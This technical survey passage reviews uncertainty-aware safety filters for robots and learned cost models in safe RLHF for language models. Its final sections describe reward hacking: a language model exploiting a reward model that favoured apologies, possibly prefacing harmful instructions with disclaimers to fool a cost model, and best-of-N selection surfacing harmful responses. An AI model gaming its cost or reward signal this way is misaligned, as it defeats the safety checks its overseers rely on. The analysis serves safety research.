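Their method, UNISafe, treats high uncertainty as failure. Several networks each predict a probability distribution for the next latent state. The uncertainty u is the spread of the combined distribution minus the average spread of the individual ones. This isolates epistemic uncertainty: u is zero if all the networks predict the same wide distribution, and large if they predict narrow ones in different places. UNISafe then replaces the safety margin ℓ with

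min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the largest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive constant. With ℓ = 0.8, ε = 1.0, u = 1.3 and κ = 1, the new margin is −0.3, which counts as a failure. The safety Bellman equation carries this negative value back to earlier states, so the fallback policy learns to turn away before it reaches unfamiliar territory.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal calibration on familiar trajectories. This limits how often the filter flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, but doesn't guarantee that it flags unfamiliar ones. In a car task where the training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. It caught 43% of the unsafe states when ε was raised by 0.3.

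They also tested UNISafe on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model, no uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Conservative value (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
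| UNISafe, total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The third filter uses a conservative loss from offline learning instead of an uncertainty estimate, and it was less safe than the plain world-model filter. The filter in the last row uses a cruder measure that doesn't separate uncertainty due to lack of knowledge from uncertainty due to chance. It failed slightly less often than standard UNISafe, which failed in one attempt out of five, but it left more than a quarter of attempts unfinished.

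Treating uncertainty as danger can also make a robot stall. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, ran UNISafe on a simulated arm that had to carry a globe past a vase. When they altered the timing of the world model or its observations, UNISafe had fewer failures than the other filters they compared. However, it classified so many states as unfamiliar that the arm often stalled.

### Critics that agree and are all wrong

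Disagreement among networks shows that an input is unfamiliar, but networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal demonstrated this with a simulated car that drove at 1.5 times its training speed whenever it entered a slippery zone. The networks had all learned the old speed from the same data, and nothing in their inputs was unfamiliar. If every network predicts that the car will move 1.0 m in a step and it moves 1.5 m, their disagreement is zero and their error is 0.5 m. UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, and across the map it was no higher inside the slippery zone than outside. Taking the highest prediction of an ensemble can't correct such a shared error either.

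In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) use the highest estimate from four cost critics with an agent that adapts to new tasks from its recent history without changing its weights. At each step, their shield compares the predicted cost of several candidate actions with the remaining budget. If an action's predicted cost exceeds the budget, the standard version makes the action less likely, by a factor of exp(−excess), rather than rejecting it.

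Suppose the remaining budget is 4. The shield first multiplies it by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task, which offsets some of the caution from using the highest prediction. With a factor of 1.25, the allowance is 5. If three sampled actions have predicted costs of 4, 6 and 8, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so the agent picks them with probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%.

Kwon and colleagues checked their critics on 50 test tasks in each of five environments. In three of these, the goals and obstacles were mostly near the edges of the map, whereas in training they had been mostly near the centre. The other two used new target speeds from the same range as in training. The check asks whether the predicted cost is at least as high as the observed cost of the next step plus the discounted prediction from there. The table compares the average of the four critics with the highest:

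| Environment | Steps that pass, average | Steps that pass, highest | Mean shortfall, average | Mean shortfall, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 66.7% | 72.2% | 169.0 | 67.2 |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% | 0.053 | 0.248 |
| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% | 11.0 | 0.104 |
| Half-cheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% | 0.257 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 88.6% | 89.9% | 1.089 | 0.719 |

The shortfalls use each critic's own scale, so they are not comparable between environments. Taking the highest prediction helped in three environments and made both measures worse in two. This can hurt partly because it raises the prediction for the next step as well as the current one. For example, if a step costs nothing and the discount is close to 1, two critics might both predict 3 now but predict 2 and 4 for the next step. Their average prediction is 3 at both steps, but their highest predictions are 3 and then 4, a shortfall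 of about 1.

A critic can pass this check and still be wrong, because the check only measures whether its predictions are consistent from one step to the next. For example, a critic that predicts zero cost throughout the approach to a hazard passes at every step until the robot enters the hazard.

In most environments, agents with the shield still did better than the same type of agent without it. On the ant, the shield cut the average cost per episode from 1.34 to 0.34 and increased reward by 31%. On the half-cheetah, where the model's predictions of the next latent state were least accurate, it cut the cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but also reduced reward by 39%. On the point robot and the car, costs were higher with the shield during the first few episodes, when the agent had little history from which to infer where the hazards were.

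Kwon and colleagues also tried a version that rejects every action over the allowance. On the half-cheetah, this raised both reward and cost. They suggest that near a hard threshold, a small error can cause an unsafe action to be classified as safe, whereas in the softer version the same error changes the action's probability only slightly.

### Evidential critics on a real robot

An evidential critic estimates its own uncertainty with a single network. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, train one to predict the risk of a future violation together with three numbers that describe how well the data support this prediction. The uncertainty is

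b / (n(k − 1))

where n is the strength of the evidence for the average, and b and k describe the noise in the training targets. With b = 0.6 and k = 3, the uncertainty is 0.15 if n = 2 and 0.6 if n = 0.5.

In their main hardware task, a robot arm learns to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or touching forbidden areas of a circuit board. A fallback policy, trained on human demonstrations of recovery, takes over if the predicted risk reaches 0.65 or the uncertainty reaches 0.45. An action with a predicted risk of 0.3 would therefore go ahead in the first case above but not in the second.

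Each method had three training sessions of three hours on the real arm. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the final policy:

| Safety critic | Unsafe events | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary critic, risk only | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| Evidential critic, risk only | 32 ± 5 | 66% |
| Evidential critic, risk and uncertainty | 15 ± 4 | 83% |

All three used the same fallback policy, so the uncertainty trigger explains most of the improvement. An extra trigger may help partly by intervening more often, and a comparison with an ordinary critic that has a lower risk threshold would help test this. The unsafe events occurred while the task policy was still learning, so the numbers don't measure the finished policy's safety.

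Shithil and Liu also added distracting objects and rearranged the cables, then tested how well the critics recognised unsafe trajectories. The evidential critic did best of those tested, but it detected only 57% of the unsafe trajectories, down from 82% in familiar conditions. An ensemble detected 43% and took about three times as long to compute.

The training loss may explain part of this weakness. It penalises strong evidence when a prediction is far from its target, but only for training samples, so nothing directly forces the evidence to be low for an input unlike any of these. The uncertainty fell steadily as Shithil and Liu added data from one failure region, so it does respond to how much data the critic has seen there.

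### Margins that adapt to recent mistakes

A filter can also adjust its threshold during deployment. Huriot and colleagues' method, ACoFi, compares each predicted safety value with an updated value that it computes after the next observation. If the prediction was 3.0 and the updated value is 2.2, the mistake is 0.8. ACoFi keeps a record of these mistakes and adds a high quantile of them to the threshold. Adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for data that change over time, sets the quantile through

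α_{t+1} = α_t + η(α − miss)

where α is the share of mistakes allowed to exceed the margin, η is a step size, and "miss" is 1 if the latest mistake exceeded it and 0 otherwise. The margin is the (1 − α_t) quantile. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04 and any other step raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, five misses in a row bring α_t to zero, and the fallback policy then takes over whatever the critic predicts.

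On the car goal task, Huriot and colleagues ran each filter 25 times for 1,000 steps:

| Filter | Unsafe steps | Steps under fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

ACoFi had far fewer unsafe steps than the filter with a fixed threshold and used the fallback policy about as often. But a step counts as unsafe when the learned safety value is negative, whether or not the car touches a hazard. If that value were wrong about a hazard, the count of unsafe steps would be wrong too. Both filters also kept the car from reaching most of its goals.

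This circularity also affects the margin, because ACoFi computes the updated value with the same learned function. In Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, the updated values were no lower than the predictions for several steps, so the recorded mistake stayed at zero, the threshold hardly changed, and the car crashed.

Cao and Bansal measure the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one it infers from the new observation. They use adaptive conformal inference to turn recent distances into a radius, then search all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 1.2, the lowest value within the radius is 0.1, and the threshold is 0.15. An ordinary safety filter, which checks only the predicted state, would allow the action, but theirs switches to a fallback policy. When a car entered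 a slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply, the radius grew, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested four filters, for a total of 480 runs, on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When a sudden jerk could have thrown the tomato out of the pan, their filter and UNISafe prevented most of the failures, while ACoFi and a plain world-model filter prevented few. The search increased the computing time from about 18 to 40 milliseconds per step, which is within the 67 milliseconds available.

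The formal guarantees for these margins are weak. With Cao and Bansal's simulation settings, the prediction error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.3 + 17/T of the steps in a run of T steps, with 95% probability. This limit is 47% for a run of 100 steps. The guarantee doesn't directly limit collisions, and it shares the weaknesses of a fixed conformal margin: the errors may cluster near hazards, and interventions may break its assumptions. The margin grows only after a prediction error, so it can't prevent an accident that occurs with the first large error.

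### From simulator to robot

A critic trained in simulation learns the consequences of simulated motors, friction and delays. Designers reduce the mismatch with the real robot by measuring that robot and varying the simulator's settings during training. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) did both for a 16-joint robot hand that has to turn and move an object without dropping it. They fitted a motor model to recordings from a single motor on a test bench. To find the delays, they played the same movement on the real and simulated hands and aligned the two in time. During training they varied friction, masses, sensor noise and latency, and pushed the object at random.

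The safety filter adds a learned correction to each action instead of switching to a separate policy, and an adjustable weight controls the size of the correction. Tests on the real hand covered 4,800 goals over 13.3 hours. With a motion-capture system tracking the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a depth camera on the wrist, the filter reduced drops from 88 to 46. If the goals were split equally between the four conditions, drop rates fell from 1.3% to 0.3% of goals with motion capture and from 7.3% to 3.8% with the camera.

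The filter reduced drops by three quarters with accurate tracking but only by about half with the camera. Poorer observations are a likely cause, but the camera version also used a different task policy and a filter trained to imitate the first one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the observations.

A critic trained in a varied simulator predicts the average risk across conditions it can't tell apart, which can be too low for the more dangerous ones. Suppose an action has a 2% risk of dropping a rough object and a 20% risk of dropping a slippery one, and training includes both equally often. A critic that can't distinguish them predicts 11%, so a filter with a 15% threshold would allow the action on the slippery object every time. Giving the critic a recent history of movements can help if it can infer from them how slippery the object is before the dangerous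 action.

### Noisy, late and altered observations

Even a critic that has learned the exact safety value of every state gives a wrong value when the sensors report the wrong state. For the car approaching the wall, a distance reading that is 1 m too long raises the value by 1 m. If the speed sensor shows 2 m/s instead of 3, the stopping distance appears to be 3 m instead of 6, and the value is 3 m too high. At 3 m/s, a distance reading that is one second old also raises the value by 3 m, which is enough to cause the late intervention in the first table. An ensemble offers little protection, because every critic in it receives the same faulty reading.

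Cao and Bansal tested delays on the arm with the dustpan by giving the filters images that were 10 steps old, or two thirds of a second. Their own filter still prevented many failures, while the best of the other three prevented half as many. In one run they examined closely, UNISafe's uncertainty score stayed below its threshold throughout, which fits their explanation that an old image looks just as familiar as a new one. The distance between predicted and observed states stayed high, because the arm had moved on and the images had not. (The arm replayed recorded actions in these runs, so they don't show whether it could have finished the task after an intervention.)

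Training on corrupted images can make a filter less sensitive to noise. Chuang and colleagues added missing pixels, random values and false objects to their simulated depth images for this purpose. Such training prepares the filter for the kinds of corruption its designer anticipated, but not necessarily for others, such as deliberate manipulation of a camera image.

Missing information is harder to detect than delayed information. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot whose internal state loses track of an obstacle hidden from view. The world model predicts a clear path, and the planner chooses it. While the obstacle stays hidden, the camera also shows a clear path, so the prediction error is small and an adaptive margin does not grow. When the obstacle comes into view, the error rises, but the robot may already be too close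 to stop.

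## Learned cost models in language-model training

To limit the harm a language model causes, developers have to learn the cost from people's judgements, because no sensor can detect harmful advice the way a simulator can detect that a robot has entered a hazard. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined such a learned cost with the constrained objective of safe reinforcement learning.

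They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write responses that score highly. Safe RLHF splits the judgements in two, because a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. It works in three steps:

1. **Collect judgements.** The language model writes several responses to each prompt. Crowdworkers label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or self-harm. They then compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
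2. **Train two models.** The reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and the cost model from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. Each gives a complete response a single number. A positive cost means harmful.
3. **Tune the language model.** The language model is the policy. It maximises average reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps average cost under a limit, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the model it started from.

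Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new judgements on the latest model's responses each time. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful before the training and 2.45% after it. Because people supplied the labels, this measure of the improvement doesn't depend on the cost model being right.

### Error in the cost signal

Safe RLHF gives every token (a word or part of one) a cost of zero except the last, which receives the cost model's score for the whole response. A critic still predicts that score from the unfinished text, but training can soon correct the prediction using the actual score. Some later methods have no critic and compare complete responses to the same prompt. Most of the error that matters therefore comes from the cost model.

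Two usual safeguards against a bad critic are checking it against measured costs averaged over many responses and updating the Lagrange multiplier from measured cost, as Safe RLHF does. Neither helps when the cost model is wrong, because the measured costs are the cost model's own scores.

The three rounds' cost models picked the more harmful response in 74% to 76% of held-out comparisons. Part of the shortfall reflects disagreement among the crowdworkers, whose agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%.

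A learned cost can also reflect how many people recognise a harm rather than how severe it is. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) assumes that a person calls a response unsafe with probability σ(C), where C is the response's cost and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Under this assumption, a crude insult that 99% of people recognise as unsafe has a cost of 4.6, while a confident medical answer that could kill someone has a cost of −1.4 if only 20% notice the danger, and so counts as safe because it is below zero.

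### Why comparisons don't fix zero

Cost models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A is judged more harmful than B) = σ( C(A) − C(B) )

Only the difference between the two costs matters. Suppose three responses to a question about cleaning products have the costs in the first column of numbers below:

| Response | Correct costs | All raised by 2 | All lowered by 3 |
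|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against mixing products | −3 | −1 | −6 |
| Explains which mixtures are dangerous | −1 | +1 | −4 |
| Gives instructions for making a toxic gas | +2 | +4 | −1 |

The costs in every column give the second response a 0.88 probability of being judged more harmful than the first, and the third a 0.95 probability of being judged more harmful than the second, so the comparisons fit all three columns equally well. With the limit at zero, however, a harmless explanation counts as harmful under the middle column's costs, and the toxic-gas instructions count as harmless under the last column's.

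People compare responses to the same prompt, so the shift can differ from prompt to prompt. Like a constant error in a critic, it cancels in the cost advantage but changes the average used to update the multiplier. If the last column were typical, a language model that always gave the harmful response would appear to be within the limit, and the penalty would fall.

Safe RLHF uses the safety labels to anchor zero. For each labelled response, the cost model's loss includes

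−log σ(s × C)

where s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. This is equivalent to comparing the response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary. For the toxic-gas instructions, the extra loss is 0.13 at the correct cost of +2 and 1.31 at −1, so training now favours the first column.

### Certifiable Safe RLHF

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. When people compare two harmless responses, the comparison raises the cost of the slightly worse one, and the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of responses. In their example, five responses give ten comparisons. With the safest response's cost held at −0.9, a second harmless response ends up with a cost of about +0.1, which counts as harmful.

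The example counts each label once per response, whereas Safe RLHF's loss includes the labels again in every comparison. Counted that way, the two forces balance where σ(C) = σ(−0.9 − C), which gives C = −0.45 however many comparisons there are. The second response stays on the harmless side, so the example doesn't establish a flaw in the published loss. (A real network could still misplace it, since one set of weights has to fit all the data.)

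The other criticism is that Safe RLHF's cost model can rate harmless responses as unsafe because they contain alarming words. It gave an unsafe rating to a reply that told a novelist a character can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues therefore drop the comparisons and train a classifier on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless ones that contain sensitive terms. They also replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average cost exceeds the limit.

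To compare the two cost models, they generated responses to 1,000 prompts with each language model and asked human experts to check the responses that each cost model rated safe:

| Responses written by | Rated by the cost model of | Rated safe | Confirmed safe by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 (91.5%) |
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 714 (90.8%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 217 (94.3%) |
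| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 898 | 842 (93.8%) |

The two models' "safe" ratings were about equally reliable, but the older model rated nearly every response unsafe. At least 714 of Safe RLHF's own responses were safe, and the older model rated at most 12% of them safe. It did no better on XSTest, an outside benchmark of 450 prompts, some harmful and others harmless but dangerous-looking. By its ratings, Safe RLHF handled 32 of these prompts correctly, compared with 412 by the new classifier's ratings and 400 by human reviewers' ratings.

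Sensitivity to keywords could cause this pattern, but so could a zero threshold set in the wrong place. Rerunning the older model with several thresholds would help distinguish these explanations. The new classifier's main advantage is rejecting fewer harmless responses. Between 6% and 9% of the responses it accepted were still harmful, and the 1,000 prompts came from the same project's curated data.

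People also compared the two language models' responses to 1,172 prompts and judged Certifiable Safe RLHF less harmful on 677, Safe RLHF less harmful on 455, and the two equal on 40. Certifiable Safe RLHF was close to even with two later methods, SACPO and P-SACPO. Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't show which change helped. Dai and colleagues had earlier found that using a safety classifier's output alone improved harmlessness much less than using their combined loss, which makes the case for dropping comparisons less clear.

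The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the fixed penalty. If the penalty's weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best policy exceeds the limit on average cost by at most ε. For rewards between 0 and 10 and an excess of 0.1, the weight must be at least 100. In an ablation, the cost model rated every response as safe at a weight of only 30, but many responses became much less helpful. The theorem's guarantee covers only the cost model's scores, so responses rated as safe may still be harmful.

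### Averages that hide severe harm

Dai and colleagues first required every response to have a cost of at most zero, then relaxed the constraint to the average cost because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. An average hides bad episodes in robotics too, but learned costs make this worse because they can be negative. Suppose 90% of a model's responses cost −2 and 10% cost +12. The average is −0.6, which meets a limit of zero although one response in ten is seriously harmful. Dai and colleagues lowered the limit to −3 in the second and third rounds, which this model would fail. A model with 90% of its responses at −6 and 10% at +20 would still pass, with an average of −3.4.

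Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, deal with a different weakness, which is that an average over a finite sample may be low by luck. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the language model under a deliberately pessimistic constraint that adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. It then tests the result on held-out prompts. At 90% confidence with a large number n of responses, the model passes if

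average cost + 1.28 × (standard deviation) / √n ≤ limit

and otherwise the method returns no model at all. The first model above, with 10% of its responses at +12, has a standard deviation of 4.2. With 1,000 responses, its upper bound is −0.6 + 0.17 = −0.43, so it passes. The test provides confidence about the average and does nothing about the harmful tenth.

HC-RLHF is formally guaranteed to return a model over the limit with a probability of at most 10%, provided that future prompts resemble the test prompts. The trained cost model again determines whether a model is over the limit. Chittepu and colleagues train that cost model only on comparisons, without Safe RLHF's labels, so its loss doesn't determine where zero lies. Adding 1 to every score would leave every comparison unchanged but raise the bound from −0.43 to +0.57, and the same language model would fail.

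The main experiment also relies on the learned cost model. HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit in 30 trials, but cost was measured with the same cost model used in training. Every candidate passed the held-out test, so the trials don't show whether the test would reject one that exceeded the limit. The only outside check used GPT-4 to compare responses from HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 100 prompts. For harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF's response on 46 prompts, Safe RLHF's on 29 and neither on 25. This is modest evidence of an improvement, but a comparison can't show that either model is safe enough.

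A later method, from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), constrains the whole distribution of costs. It sorts the costs of the new model's responses and those of a reference model, compares them quantile by quantile, and requires the total improvement to reach a set amount. The aim is for the new model to have lower costs at every quantile, including the highest.

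The quantity that Chittepu and colleagues constrain adds up the improvements across quantiles but ignores any quantiles that got worse. Suppose the reference model's four quartile costs are −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the new model's are −6, −4, −2 and 12. The first three improve by 4 each and the fourth counts as zero, so the average improvement is 3 even though the worst quarter became much more harmful. The researchers acknowledge that the measure doesn't by itself show that one distribution is better at every quantile. Their weighted version can put more emphasis on the highest costs. With all the weight on the worst quarter, the improvement would be zero and the new model would fail the constraint. They report less harmful responses than Safe RLHF's at competitive helpfulness, including on prompts unlike those in training. The method still relies on a learned cost model, so if that model gives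 a severely harmful response a cost of −1.4, the response won't appear in the high-cost tail.

### Optimising against the cost model

Training favours responses that the cost model scores too low, just as a robot's policy favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the equivalent problem for reward models and notes that the language model may start producing kinds of response that were rare or absent in the original data.

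*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model exploited this so persistently that training collapsed. A cost model that gives low scores to responses with responsible-sounding disclaimers could fail similarly, because the language model could learn to put disclaimers before harmful instructions.

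Selecting among finished responses creates the same pressure without any training. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies systems that sample N responses, discard those a learned filter rejects and return the one with the highest reward. Suppose one response in 200 is harmful but passes the filter, and these responses get the highest rewards. The system then returns a harmful response 0.5% of the time with one sample, 4.9% with ten and 39% with a hundred, although the filter hasn't changed. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a calibrated multiplier instead of a hard filter, but also treats the cost model as fixed and correct.

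Existing results give little evidence of how fast a cost model's error grows under optimisation. In Safe RLHF, the cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% and 85.88% in the next two. But each round had a new cost model and new test data, and the later rounds included prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses, so harder test cases may explain the drop.

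Certifiable Safe RLHF gives mixed evidence on whether training a language model against a classifier makes the classifier's errors worse. On the 1,000 prompts, its classifier wrongly accepted 72 responses from Safe RLHF but only 56 from the language model trained against it. On XSTest, the classifier credited Safe RLHF with 12 more correct responses than human reviewers did, and its own language model with 18 more. Neither difference is large. A cleaner experiment would freeze one cost model, save the language model at several stages of training, and have people label responses from each stage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, treats growth in the gap between a learned score and its real target as something to measure, because stronger optimisation doesn't always widen it.

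Any error in the original cost model would affect many later studies. Du and colleagues use released Safe RLHF cost models both to adjust the multiplier in one version of their method and to score their main results. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes its harm signal from one of these models, with the limit set at zero. When scored this way, Safe RLHF's final model beat Du and colleagues' method on one of two test sets. This is weak evidence that it is safer, because the cost model used for scoring came from the same project.

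The most direct remedy is to collect new judgements on what the language model now writes, as Safe RLHF did between rounds. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) builds this into reward-model training by updating the reward model on the responses that expose its weaknesses. In Du and colleagues' theory, the bound on constraint violation grows when the comparison data poorly represent the language model's responses. To set the multiplier in the theoretical version of their method, several people judge whether each sampled response is safe, and the share who say "unsafe" is converted into a cost. If three in ten say "unsafe", the cost is ln(0.3/0.7), about −0.85.

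*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses human feedback instead of a learned cost model to estimate both the direction of improvement and the distance to the constraint limit. The method is meant to keep every policy run during training within the harmlessness constraints. Because people judge safety directly, their judgements determine where the limit lies, and the language model has no fixed score to exploit. However, the method needs new human labels throughout training and still misses any harm the reviewers don't recognise.
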